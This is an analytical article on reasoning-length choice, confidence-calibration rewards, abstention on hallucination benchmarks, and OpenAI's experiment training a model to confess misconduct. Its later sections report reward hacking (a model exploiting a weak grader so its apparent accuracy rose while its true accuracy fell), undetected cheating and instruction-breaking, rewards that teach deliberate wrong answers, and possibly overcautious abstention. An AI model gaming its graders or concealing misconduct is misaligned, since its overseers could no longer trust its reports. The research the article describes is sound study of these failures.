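A single model can make a similar choice between answering at once and reasoning at length. *Learning When to Think* (2026) shows that the savings depend on the mix of questions. Its model, trained to choose how long to reason, used 76% fewer tokens than the original model on GSM8K, where most problems are easy, but only 12% fewer on AIME, where nearly all of them need long reasoning. The model in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) skipped reasoning on up to 77.6% of questions in MATH-500 but reasoned more often on AIME.

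Such a model loses accuracy when it mistakes a hard question for an easy one. In a test of 500 questions, *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) compared two thresholds for giving a short answer. With the stricter threshold, the model gave 62 short answers and got 83.8% of all questions right. With the looser one, it gave 155 short answers and got 82.2% right, which is eight fewer correct answers.

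*When2Think* (2026) calls this loss on hard questions an "efficiency tax". On AIME 2024, two earlier methods for shortening reasoning reduced accuracy by 10.0 and 1.3 points. The paper's method used 28% fewer tokens than the original model and raised accuracy from 46% to 56%. The contest has only 30 problems, so the gain is about three problems, but it shows that a model can use less reasoning without scoring lower.

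Commercial models now make this choice too. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude decides for each request whether to reason before answering and how much. Amazon's AWS documentation lists this as the only reasoning mode for the 2026 models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Customers can still choose an effort level. At the default high level, Claude almost always reasons first, and at lower levels it may skip reasoning for simpler problems. These sources describe the product and are not evidence that Claude judges difficulty accurately.

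Anthropic acknowledges that lower effort means "some reduction in capability" in return for speed and lower cost. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* adds that in programming, effort affects how many files Claude reads and how much it checks. At lower effort, Claude is more likely to ask the user for missing information than to work it out itself, which saves tokens but takes up the user's time.

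## Training models to report their own doubts and misconduct

Stopping early and calling a larger model work only as well as the model's confidence estimates. Developers can improve those estimates by training the model to report its doubts, but it might then get fewer answers right, and it uses extra tokens whenever it writes about its uncertainty. Researchers have measured both effects since 2025, mostly on small models. OpenAI has also trained a much more capable model to admit when it broke its instructions.

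### Why rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing

Developers usually train reasoning models with RL that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. As on many leaderboards, errors carry no penalty (λ = 0), so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". The reward also doesn't depend on stated confidence, so claiming to be certain of a guess doesn't lower a model's reward.

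Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test in which the model has to combine facts from two paragraphs mixed with several irrelevant ones. They removed one of the two useful paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model's chance of answering correctly varied widely.

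Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness raised a model's accuracy on HotpotQA from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the trained model's stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50). Its expected calibration error was 0.37, the same as for a model with 63% accuracy that always stated 100% confidence.

Isha Puri, one of the researchers, says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* that ordinary RL training hurts calibration. The evidence for this comes from six tests unlike the training questions, where expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.40 to 0.46 after correctness-only training, while accuracy hardly changed. On HotpotQA, the training dataset, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model got more answers right while its confidence stayed high.

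The harm also varies between experiments. When Damani and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the same questions, its ECE on unfamiliar tests rose only from 0.28 to 0.29. When Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained the same model on mathematics, its ECE on unfamiliar tests rose from 0.34 to 0.48. Correctness-only RL doesn't always make calibration much worse, but in all these experiments it left the model badly overconfident.

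### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues call their alternative reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model answers the question and then states its confidence, q, as a number between 0 and 1. Its reward is correctness minus the Brier score:

R = z − (q − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 50% confidence, a right answer earns 0.75 and a wrong one loses 0.25.

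DeepSeek's proof-writing model earned the most by giving the likelier verdict, whereas RLCR rewards a model for stating how likely its answer is to be right. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The second term penalizes misstating the chance of success, and it is zero when q equals p. A model that reports its confidence honestly therefore earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With honest confidence, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09. Answering wrongly on purpose with zero confidence earns nothing, which is worse than an honest attempt with any chance of success.

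The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by stating its true probability. Other proper scoring rules can go wrong when a developer combines them with a reward for correctness. The log score adds ln q to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − q) to the reward for a wrong one. With honest confidence, the expected reward becomes

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

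For a question that the model has an even chance of getting right, this is about −0.19. If the model instead gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states zero confidence, it earns 0. The reward therefore favours a deliberate error over an honest attempt. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that this holds whenever the chance of success is below about 65%.

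Damani and colleagues proved that a bonus for right answers can be safely combined with a confidence penalty only if, at every stated confidence q, the bonus is at least as large as the extra penalty a right answer can bring. For the Brier score, that extra penalty is (1 − q)² − q², or 1 − 2q, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. For the log score, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no fixed bonus is enough.

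The problem also appeared in a small experiment. A model saw up to five draws from a lottery with five outcomes and unknown odds, and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. After training with the log score, it did so almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy. A model trained with the Brier score predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly, with an expected calibration error of 0.02. On HotpotQA, training with the log score did not cause this collapse, but accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% with the Brier score.

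### The cost in tokens and accuracy

During RLCR training on HotpotQA, the model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty between its answer and its confidence figure. To separate the effect of the analysis from the effect of the reward, Damani and colleagues tested both trained models with and without it:

| Training | Written analysis | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA tokens | Accuracy on unfamiliar tests | ECE on unfamiliar tests | Tokens on unfamiliar tests |
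|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 63.0% | 0.37 | 92 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 142 |
| Correctness only | Yes | 62.3% | 0.34 | 224 | 52.6% | 0.39 | 221 |
| RLCR | Yes | 62.1% | 0.03 | 249 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 300 |
| RLCR | No | 61.7% | 0.09 | 113 | 56.5% | 0.26 | 179 |

The full version of RLCR used 2.7 times as many tokens on HotpotQA as the correctness-only model. Most of the extra tokens were in the model's analysis of its doubts, and leaving that out reduced the increase to 23% while keeping most of the improvement in calibration. Instructing the correctness-only model to write such an analysis more than doubled its output and hardly improved its calibration, so RLCR's reward mattered much more than the written analysis. The RLCR model gives its answer before the analysis, so a user could read the answer without waiting for the rest, though the customer would still pay for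 the extra tokens.

The gap between 62.1% and 63.0% is nine questions in a test of 1,000, which could be due to chance. However, RLCR was also slightly less accurate than correctness-only training in three other comparisons on familiar tasks, by 0.2 percentage points in mathematics, 0.4 with OLMo-2-7B and 0.9 with Qwen3-8B. On unfamiliar tests, its accuracy ranged from 1.6 points lower to 2.3 points higher. A loss of up to one point on familiar tasks fits these results better than MIT EECS's description of RLCR as having no loss in accuracy.

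A model can easily make up a loss of this size if wrong answers are penalized. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer (λ = 1), getting 0.9 fewer questions right in every hundred lowers the score by 1.8 points. Declining a question the model has a 30% chance of getting right raises the score by 0.4 points on average, so the model needs to decline only about five such questions per hundred to break even. With no penalty (λ = 0), declining questions can't make up for the loss.

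Developers can also estimate confidence without retraining the model that answers. Damani and colleagues trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to judge the first one's answers. This left accuracy unchanged and gave an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA, but an operator would have to run both models. Averaging the probabilities that the correctness-only model gave to the tokens in its answer takes even less computation. On HotpotQA this average ranked answers slightly better than RLCR did (an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.69), and relabelling could have corrected its poor calibration. On unfamiliar tests, though, RLCR's AUROC was 0.68, against 0.60 for token probabilities and 0.58 for the second model. RLCR's advantage is therefore clearest on kinds of questions for which an operator has no past results.

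### The warm-up that lowered accuracy

When Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, it wrote vague analyses that rarely mentioned specific steps in its solutions. They therefore tried a supervised warm-up before RL, training the model to imitate 500 examples that combined its own solutions with analyses by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model.

The warm-up made the model better at judging its mathematical answers, raising AUROC to 0.78 from 0.67 with plain RLCR. Its accuracy in mathematics was 72.2%, compared with 72.9% for correctness-only training. But on unfamiliar tests its accuracy was only 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for correctness-only training and 50.9% for plain RLCR.

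Damani and colleagues first suspected that the warm-up had made the model forget things it had known, but when they read its responses, they found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then gave an unrelated number as its final answer. They added an instruction not to enter numbers for non-mathematical questions, and accuracy rose to 49.8%. Most of the loss therefore came from a formatting habit learned in mathematical training, not directly from self-assessment, though a developer who hadn't read the responses could still have released a much worse model.

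### Using better confidence to get more answers right

DeepConf weights votes by token probabilities, but a model's stated confidence can also serve as the weight. If three attempts give answer A with 30% confidence each and two give answer B with 80% confidence each, a majority vote chooses A, while a vote weighted by confidence chooses B by 1.6 to 0.9.

Damani and colleagues tested this weighted vote with the RLCR model on seven sets of questions. On average, it beat an ordinary vote, a vote weighted by token probabilities, and choosing the single most confident answer. All these methods used the RLCR model's own answers, so the experiment doesn't show that RLCR would beat a vote by the correctness-only model. On HotpotQA, the correctness-only model could make more than twice as many attempts as RLCR with the full analysis, using the same number of tokens.

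Rechecking confidence in a single answer helped the model much less. When Damani and colleagues had it write several analyses of the same answer and averaged the resulting confidence figures, calibration improved only modestly because the figures were usually similar.

### Models that state a confidence and models that are told a threshold

An operator might prefer to train a model directly to decline questions it is unsure about. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Qwen3-4B, using the exam rule from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. For each training problem, they chose a random threshold t, told the model its value, and set the penalty for a wrong answer to match.

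The trained model refused about equally often at every threshold. It refused too often even at t = 0, where it should have answered everything, and its accuracy at t = 0 was often lower than that of a model with ordinary RL training. The earlier finding was that stating a penalty rarely changes how often models abstain, and here training on the penalties didn't help either.

Wu and colleagues had more success when the model stated a confidence and a simple program compared it with the threshold. They rescaled the rewards to keep them within fixed limits, then trained the model on its average reward over all possible thresholds. If all thresholds are equally likely, this average is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the same as the RLCR reward. Operators with different penalties for error can use the same model, because each can set a threshold without retraining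 the model.

On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, the model with this training solved 39.5%, against 36.1% after correctness-only RL. That difference could be chance, but its AUROC also rose from 0.79 to 0.90. Wu and colleagues also asked several leading models of 2025 to state their confidence, without giving them any new training. They report each model's accuracy and how often it either answered correctly or declined a problem it would have got wrong, when it declined everything below 50% confidence. From these two figures one can work out its score with a penalty of 1 point per error:

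| Model | Problems solved when answering all 100 | Points at λ = 1 when declining below 50% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, correctness-only RL | 36.1 | −25.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to state its confidence | 39.5 | 17.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0 | 39.8 |

Calibration training raised the small model's score by about 43 points. This put it ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved many more problems but rarely flagged its wrong answers as doubtful. GPT-5 stayed well ahead because it solved far more problems and was also better than Gemini at declining the ones it would get wrong. If errors carry no penalty, the models rank by how many problems they solved, and the small model comes well behind both.

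Some of this self-knowledge carried over to a subject the model hadn't been trained on. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, its AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.56 for the original Qwen3-4B. But it was still far too confident. It answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, and its calibration error was 0.46, compared with 0.10 for GPT-5.

Wu and colleagues also got good estimates from the critic, a second network that some RL methods already use to predict a model's reward during training. The critic's prediction at the end of an answer was better calibrated on BeyondAIME than the model's stated confidence, and it required no extra tokens. It carried over less well to SimpleQA, where its calibration error was 0.67.

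### Rewards that teach a model to give up

RLCR gives correctness and calibration equal weight, and changing that balance can train a model to give wrong answers. If the penalty for misstated confidence is doubled, the expected reward for an honest attempt becomes p(2p − 1), where p is the chance of success. This is negative whenever p is below 50%, so on those questions the model gets a higher reward for giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

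Tan and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with three models of up to 4 billion parameters. One of their tests was a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing, and another was DeepMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. These are the percentages of correct answers from Qwen2.5-3B after training with different rewards:

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, medium |
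|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 39.4 |
| RLCR | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 38.0 |
| RLCR with the confidence penalty doubled | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Brier–log hybrid | 61.1 | 40.0 | 19.2 | 22.6 |
| Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if it was giving up where its chances were worst. Tan and colleagues found it replying "Unknown" with zero confidence. On DeepMath, it gave up on nearly every question. But on the ordinary version of HotpotQA, with no paragraphs missing, the same reward lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. A developer who tested a faulty reward only on fairly easy questions could miss the problem.

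The hybrid reward is different because, in theory, it never makes a deliberate error worthwhile. Tan and colleagues describe models trained with such rewards as largely similar in accuracy to models trained only for correctness, but on DeepMath the hybrid lost 13 to 20 points, depending on difficulty, while RLCR lost about 1.4 to 2.1.

One possible reason is that these rewards are very small for attempts at hard questions. A model with a 10% chance of success receives an average reward of 0.1 from correctness-only training, 0.01 from RLCR and about 0.005 from the hybrid. An honest attempt still receives more reward than giving up, but the difference may be too small for training to pick up reliably. If so, calibration training should reduce accuracy most where a model is still learning to solve hard problems.

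### Accuracy losses in other models

In October 2026, Lee and Lee compared RLCR with their own method, RL-ARC, which asks a model for its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. When the answer is right, RL-ARC deducts points for a gap between the two figures. When the answer is wrong, it deducts points for high confidence in the reasoning, on top of RLCR's usual penalty. They trained three models on mathematics and got these accuracy figures:

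| Model | Mathematics: correctness only | Mathematics: RLCR | Mathematics: RL-ARC | Unfamiliar tests: correctness only | Unfamiliar tests: RLCR | Unfamiliar tests: RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 47.6% | 46.0% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 47.2% | 51.0% | 51.6% |
| Llama-8B | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% | 40.5% | 42.1% | 43.3% |

RLCR's loss of 7.4 points with Llama-8B is much larger than any loss that Damani and colleagues reported on familiar tasks. Lee and Lee had an interest in showing that their own method, RL-ARC, was better, and it has two extra settings they could tune, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to RLCR. But RL-ARC also made all three models less accurate in mathematics than correctness-only training did. The smallest losses mean little, because the mathematics tests include two AIME contests with only 30 problems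 each.

On unfamiliar tests, correctness-only training lowered the scores of Qwen3-8B and Llama-8B by four to five points, and both calibration methods prevented part or all of that loss. RL-ARC also had the lowest calibration error on these tests for every model, between 0.16 and 0.19.

Another approach leaves the model's answers unchanged. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B write its answers first, then trained a small add-on that only estimates uncertainty. An operator can switch on the add-on after the model has answered, so it can't change the answer. To create the training targets, they measured how much the model's answers varied when it tried the same question repeatedly, then used questions with known answers to convert that variation into a probability.

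This lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.07 on general-knowledge questions and from 0.32 to 0.03 on the mathematics test GSM8K, which wasn't part of the training. An add-on trained with the Brier score alone ranked GSM8K answers equally well, but its ECE there was 0.33, no better than the original model's. Because the answers stay fixed, the add-on can't learn to give up on hard questions the way Tan and colleagues' models did. The remaining drawback is that the model has to write extra text to estimate its uncertainty.

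None of these researchers trained a model with more than 8 billion parameters, so their results don't show how much accuracy, if any, a frontier model (one of the most capable available) would lose from calibration training. A larger model might learn both skills without a trade-off, but its developers also train it on harder problems, on which rewards like RLCR give the least credit for an attempt.

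### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment on a related kind of self-report. Researchers trained GPT-5 Thinking, a frontier model at the time, to report whether it had followed its instructions. After the model answers a user, the operator can request a confession. The model then lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

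In one example, a user asked for a letter from a chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. If the model cheats on a task and then admits it, the admission raises its confession reward without lowering its task reward. RLCR instead combines correctness and confidence in a single reward, so a badly chosen balance can give the model an incentive to answer wrongly, which separate rewards remove.

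OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misconduct, such as cheating, breaking instructions and inventing facts. On average, it misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of all answers. The share of its misconduct that it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if it misbehaved in half of its answers, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

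The researchers also trained a model with a weak, easily fooled grader that scored both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, so its apparent accuracy rose while its true accuracy fell. Its confessions meanwhile became more honest, until it admitted nearly all its failures to comply. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a false account that convinces the grader. This may not hold for a more capable model, which could find convincing lies easier to write.

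The effect on the main task is less clear. OpenAI's article mentions a control model trained the same way without confessions, but doesn't compare the two models' performance on ordinary tasks. Separate rewards don't rule out an effect, because the same network produces both the answer and the confession. In one of Damani and colleagues' experiments, HotpotQA accuracy was 63.0% before further training that rewarded only the analysis and confidence figure, and 62.0% after, a difference small enough to be chance. In deployment, a confession requires extra tokens only if the operator requests one, and the user already has the answer by then.

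OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept that used little compute and data. Confessions reveal misconduct but don't prevent it, so an operator still has to reject or repair the bad answer. Most missed cases came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't recognised its mistake. Confessions are therefore better at exposing shortcuts a model can recognise than errors it can't detect.

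## Question-answering models that guess and models that abstain

Most public leaderboards rank language models by correct answers alone, so a model that abstains when uncertain can rank below one that has no more knowledge but guesses.

OpenAI published an example in September 2025, in its article on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. It compared two of its own models on SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts:

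| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right answers as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |

o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but it also gives 49 more wrong answers per hundred questions. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses λ points, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26λ and o4-mini scores 24 − 75λ. The scores are equal when λ is 2/49, or about 0.04, so o4-mini scores lower if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 4% of the credit for a right one. OpenAI rounded its figures to whole percentages, so the exact break-even point could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.06.

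With a penalty of one point per error, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4 and o4-mini scores −51, both worse than the 0 a program would score by declining every question. GPT-5-thinking-mini was the more careful model, but it still answered too many questions for a test with that penalty.

The comparison doesn't show how much accuracy GPT-5-thinking-mini lost by abstaining, because the two models also differ in which facts they learned. If they had learned the same facts, o4-mini's extra 51 attempts would have produced two right answers and 49 wrong ones, a success rate of 4%. But the newer model may have learned more than o4-mini and abstained on some questions it could have answered correctly, in which case abstaining lowered its accuracy by more than two points.

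### Why accuracy-only tests encourage guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* traces invented answers to two stages of a model's development. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Spelling mistakes disappear as models improve because spelling follows regular patterns, but birthdays don't, so a model that has rarely or never seen a particular person's birthday can only produce a plausible date. When the researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, it gave three different wrong dates. It also gave three wrong titles for his dissertation.

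Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but developers want their models to do well on tests, and most tests reward guessing. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, and declining earns nothing. Over thousands of questions, the guessing model scores higher. Even a penalty of just over 1/364 of a point per wrong answer would remove this advantage, because random guesses at birthdays would then lose points on average.

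The researchers don't think a separate hallucination test would change much, because developers would still have hundreds of tests that score only accuracy to do well on. They want the main tests to penalise errors and state the penalty in the instructions, using the exam rule described earlier.

In the experiments described earlier, most models hardly changed how often they abstained when the stated penalty rose, even by a factor of a thousand. The proposal therefore depends on developers responding to the new scores by training their models differently.

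Developers can also resist the incentive to build models that guess. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than its predecessor. A company may accept a lower test score if it expects users to prefer fewer errors.

### A leaderboard that subtracts wrong answers

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a test that penalises errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 6,000 questions, which come from academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software and other fields. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted.

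The main result is a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and declining a question does not change it. This is equivalent to a penalty of one point per error (λ = 1), so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct. A model that answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, gets nine wrong and declines one has a hallucination rate of 90%, although only about 9% of its answers are wrong.

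Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy of the models in the launch results, but Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first on net score, which penalises errors, because it hallucinated less.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook both because it answered more questions correctly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports a net score of 13, against 4.8 for Claude 4.1 Opus, and accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's. Yet the model's hallucination rate was 88%, meaning it rarely declined a question it couldn't answer. A large enough advantage in accuracy can outweigh poor self-assessment, even on a benchmark that penalizes errors.

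Only four of the 40 models Artificial Analysis had tested by then scored above 0. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored 0, matching or beating the other 36.

### Google's models guess less

Over the following year, Google's models went from almost always guessing to often abstaining. Two Claude models from Anthropic, released in September 2026, are included for comparison:

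| Model | Question set | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | v1 | 54% | 41% | 5% | 88% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | v1 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 50% | 33 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | v1.1 | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | v1.1 | 66% | 18% | 16% | 53% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

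Some of these figures are calculated from the others. For example, a model's share of wrong answers is its accuracy minus its net score, or its hallucination rate times the share of questions it didn't get right. Rounding makes some rows differ by a point. The accuracy for Opus 5.5 comes from its second-highest effort setting and the net score from its highest, so its other figures are approximate.

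The change from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro is the best evidence in the table that a model can guess much less and keep nearly all its accuracy. The share of wrong answers fell from about 41% to 22%, and the net score rose by 20 points. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed accuracy as 56% for the older model and 55% for the newer one, so abstaining seems to have lowered accuracy by about one point at most. But the newer model may have known slightly more, in which case abstaining lowered accuracy by more than these figures show.

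The two Gemini 4 models answered a different set of questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original set, now called v1, with v1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy to distinguish between models, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. It warns that scores on the two sets aren't directly comparable. Most models scored lower on v1.1, but Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy rose from 67.2% to 68%, so there is no simple way to convert between the scores. Argon's 48% on v1.1 therefore doesn't show that it knows less than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got 55% on v1.

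Scores can also change when the questions stay the same. Artificial Analysis has more than once changed the model that grades the answers, most recently in August 2026. Claude Fable 5's net score was 40 in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and 43 on its August leaderboard. The new grader is a likely reason. A difference of two or three points between models tested months apart may therefore mean little.

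Comparing models within v1.1 is fairer. As of 1 November 2026, Carbon had the highest net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 54, followed by Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and Carbon had the second lowest, 11%.

### Whether Argon abstained too often

About 96% of Argon's answers were right. On this test, a question is worth answering if the chance of being right is above 50%. Argon's high accuracy could mean it was too cautious, but that depends on its chances on the questions it declined. It was right to decline them if it had almost no chance, but if it had a 70% chance on some of them, it gave up an average of 0.4 points on each of those.

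The clearest test would be to make Argon answer every question and see how often it was right on the ones it had declined. Without that test, Carbon is the nearest comparison, because Google released it about two weeks after Argon. Per hundred questions, Carbon gave about ten more right answers than Argon and two or three more wrong ones. That is a success rate of about 80% on the extra answers, far above the 50% needed to break even. If Argon could have done equally well on those questions, its caution lowered its net score by about eight points.

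Carbon may simply have more knowledge, though. Among models with public weights, Artificial Analysis finds a strong relationship between size and accuracy on this test, so a difference in size could explain the whole gap. Argon probably did decline some questions it would have got right, since a ten-point gain in knowledge within two weeks would be large, but the number of such questions is unknown.

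For some users, Argon's caution would be worth having even if it did hold back good answers. These are the points per hundred questions at different penalties for an error:

| Model | No penalty | 1 point | 4 points | 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 46 | 40 | 29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 54 | 40 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66 | 48 | −6 | −96 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 46 | −20 | −130 |

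The ranking with no penalty for errors is the exact reverse of the ranking with a nine-point penalty. Carbon beats both Claude models once the penalty exceeds about 0.6 points. Argon overtakes Carbon at about four points, though this could be anywhere between three and five because the published figures are rounded.

A penalty of nine points corresponds to a user who wants an answer only if it is at least 90% likely to be right, as a lawyer checking a precedent might. A student looking for a lead might care very little about errors and prefer Fable 5.1. A refusal hides the answer from both users, which helps only the first. If a model gave its best answer and said how confident it was, as calibration training teaches it to, each user could apply their own threshold.

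### Claude models that know more and guess more

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly on v1.1 than any other model, but about 24% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with about 7% for Carbon. Opus 5.5 was close to Fable 5.1 on both measures, with slightly fewer right answers and noticeably fewer wrong ones.

Anthropic's models had moved in this direction for some time. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led because of its low hallucination rate. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Opus 5 tended to answer more often even when uncertain, with a hallucination rate of 50%. In August, Artificial Analysis listed Opus 5 with an accuracy of 61% and a net score of 37, which imply a hallucination rate of about 62%. The change of grader may explain some of the difference, or the two figures may come from different effort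 settings.

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1 on the original questions. The model attempted 93.4% of them, compared with 87.8% for Opus 5. Its accuracy was 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. These two changes offset each other, so the net score stayed level.

Per hundred questions, Fable 5.1 gave only 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong answers than Fable 5. It therefore scores higher than Fable 5 on a test that deducts less than one point per error, and lower on a test that deducts more.

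The nine-point rise in the hallucination rate makes the change look bigger than it was. The rate is the share of wrong answers among questions a model got wrong or left unanswered, and Fable 5.1 had fewer of those questions in total. If it had given as many wrong answers as Fable 5, its rate would still have been about 67%, up from Fable 5's 63.6%.

### Why a tiny model can have a very low hallucination rate

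MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, had the lowest hallucination rate on the August 2026 leaderboard, at 1%. Another small model had the next lowest, at 12%. Neither is a serious rival to Claude or Gemini as a source of facts.

A model can reach a hallucination rate of zero by declining every question. Suppose a small model gets two questions right out of 100, gets one wrong and declines 97. That rate is about 1%, but its net score is only 1. A blanket rule to decline nearly every question would give almost the same results.

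A model can also judge its own knowledge more easily when it knows nothing about a subject. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can say that it doesn't know, while a model that knows some Māori has to work out whether it knows enough to answer. This is hard for facts a model has seen only a few times, and large models have picked up many of these. According to the paper, being calibrated also takes much less computation than being accurate, so a small model could still judge its own knowledge well, but its low hallucination rate doesn't prove that it does.

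When companies advertise a low hallucination rate, it should be read together with accuracy. Argon had a lower rate than Gemini 4 Carbon, although the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the least likely to hallucinate. Carbon had the highest net score because it combined a fairly low rate with ten more right answers per hundred than Argon.

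### How abstaining put Carbon in first place

Many people compare models by a single number, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Version 5.0, introduced in October 2026, is a weighted average of nine tests in office work, coding, science and general knowledge. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for the non-hallucination rate, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate. Tom's Hardware reported that Carbon led the new index with 59 points. Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57.

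Carbon's lead over Opus 5.5 was smaller than the advantage it gained by hallucinating less. These are the points that each model gets from AA-Omniscience under the actual weights, and what it would get if the whole 15% went to accuracy:

| Source of points | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, at 10% | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| Non-hallucination, at 5% | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Total under the actual weights | 10.3 | 9.0 |
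| Total if accuracy had the full 15% | 8.7 | 9.9 |

Carbon would lose about 1.5 points and Opus 5.5 would gain about one, putting Opus 5.5 ahead by about 1.5 points. The published scores are rounded to whole numbers, so Carbon's real lead could have been anything from just above zero to just below two, and Opus 5.5's lead under the new weights could be anything from about 0.5 to 2.5. These estimates assume that Opus 5.5's accuracy is 66%. If its accuracy at the highest setting were 65%, its lead would shrink by about 0.3 points but wouldn't disappear.

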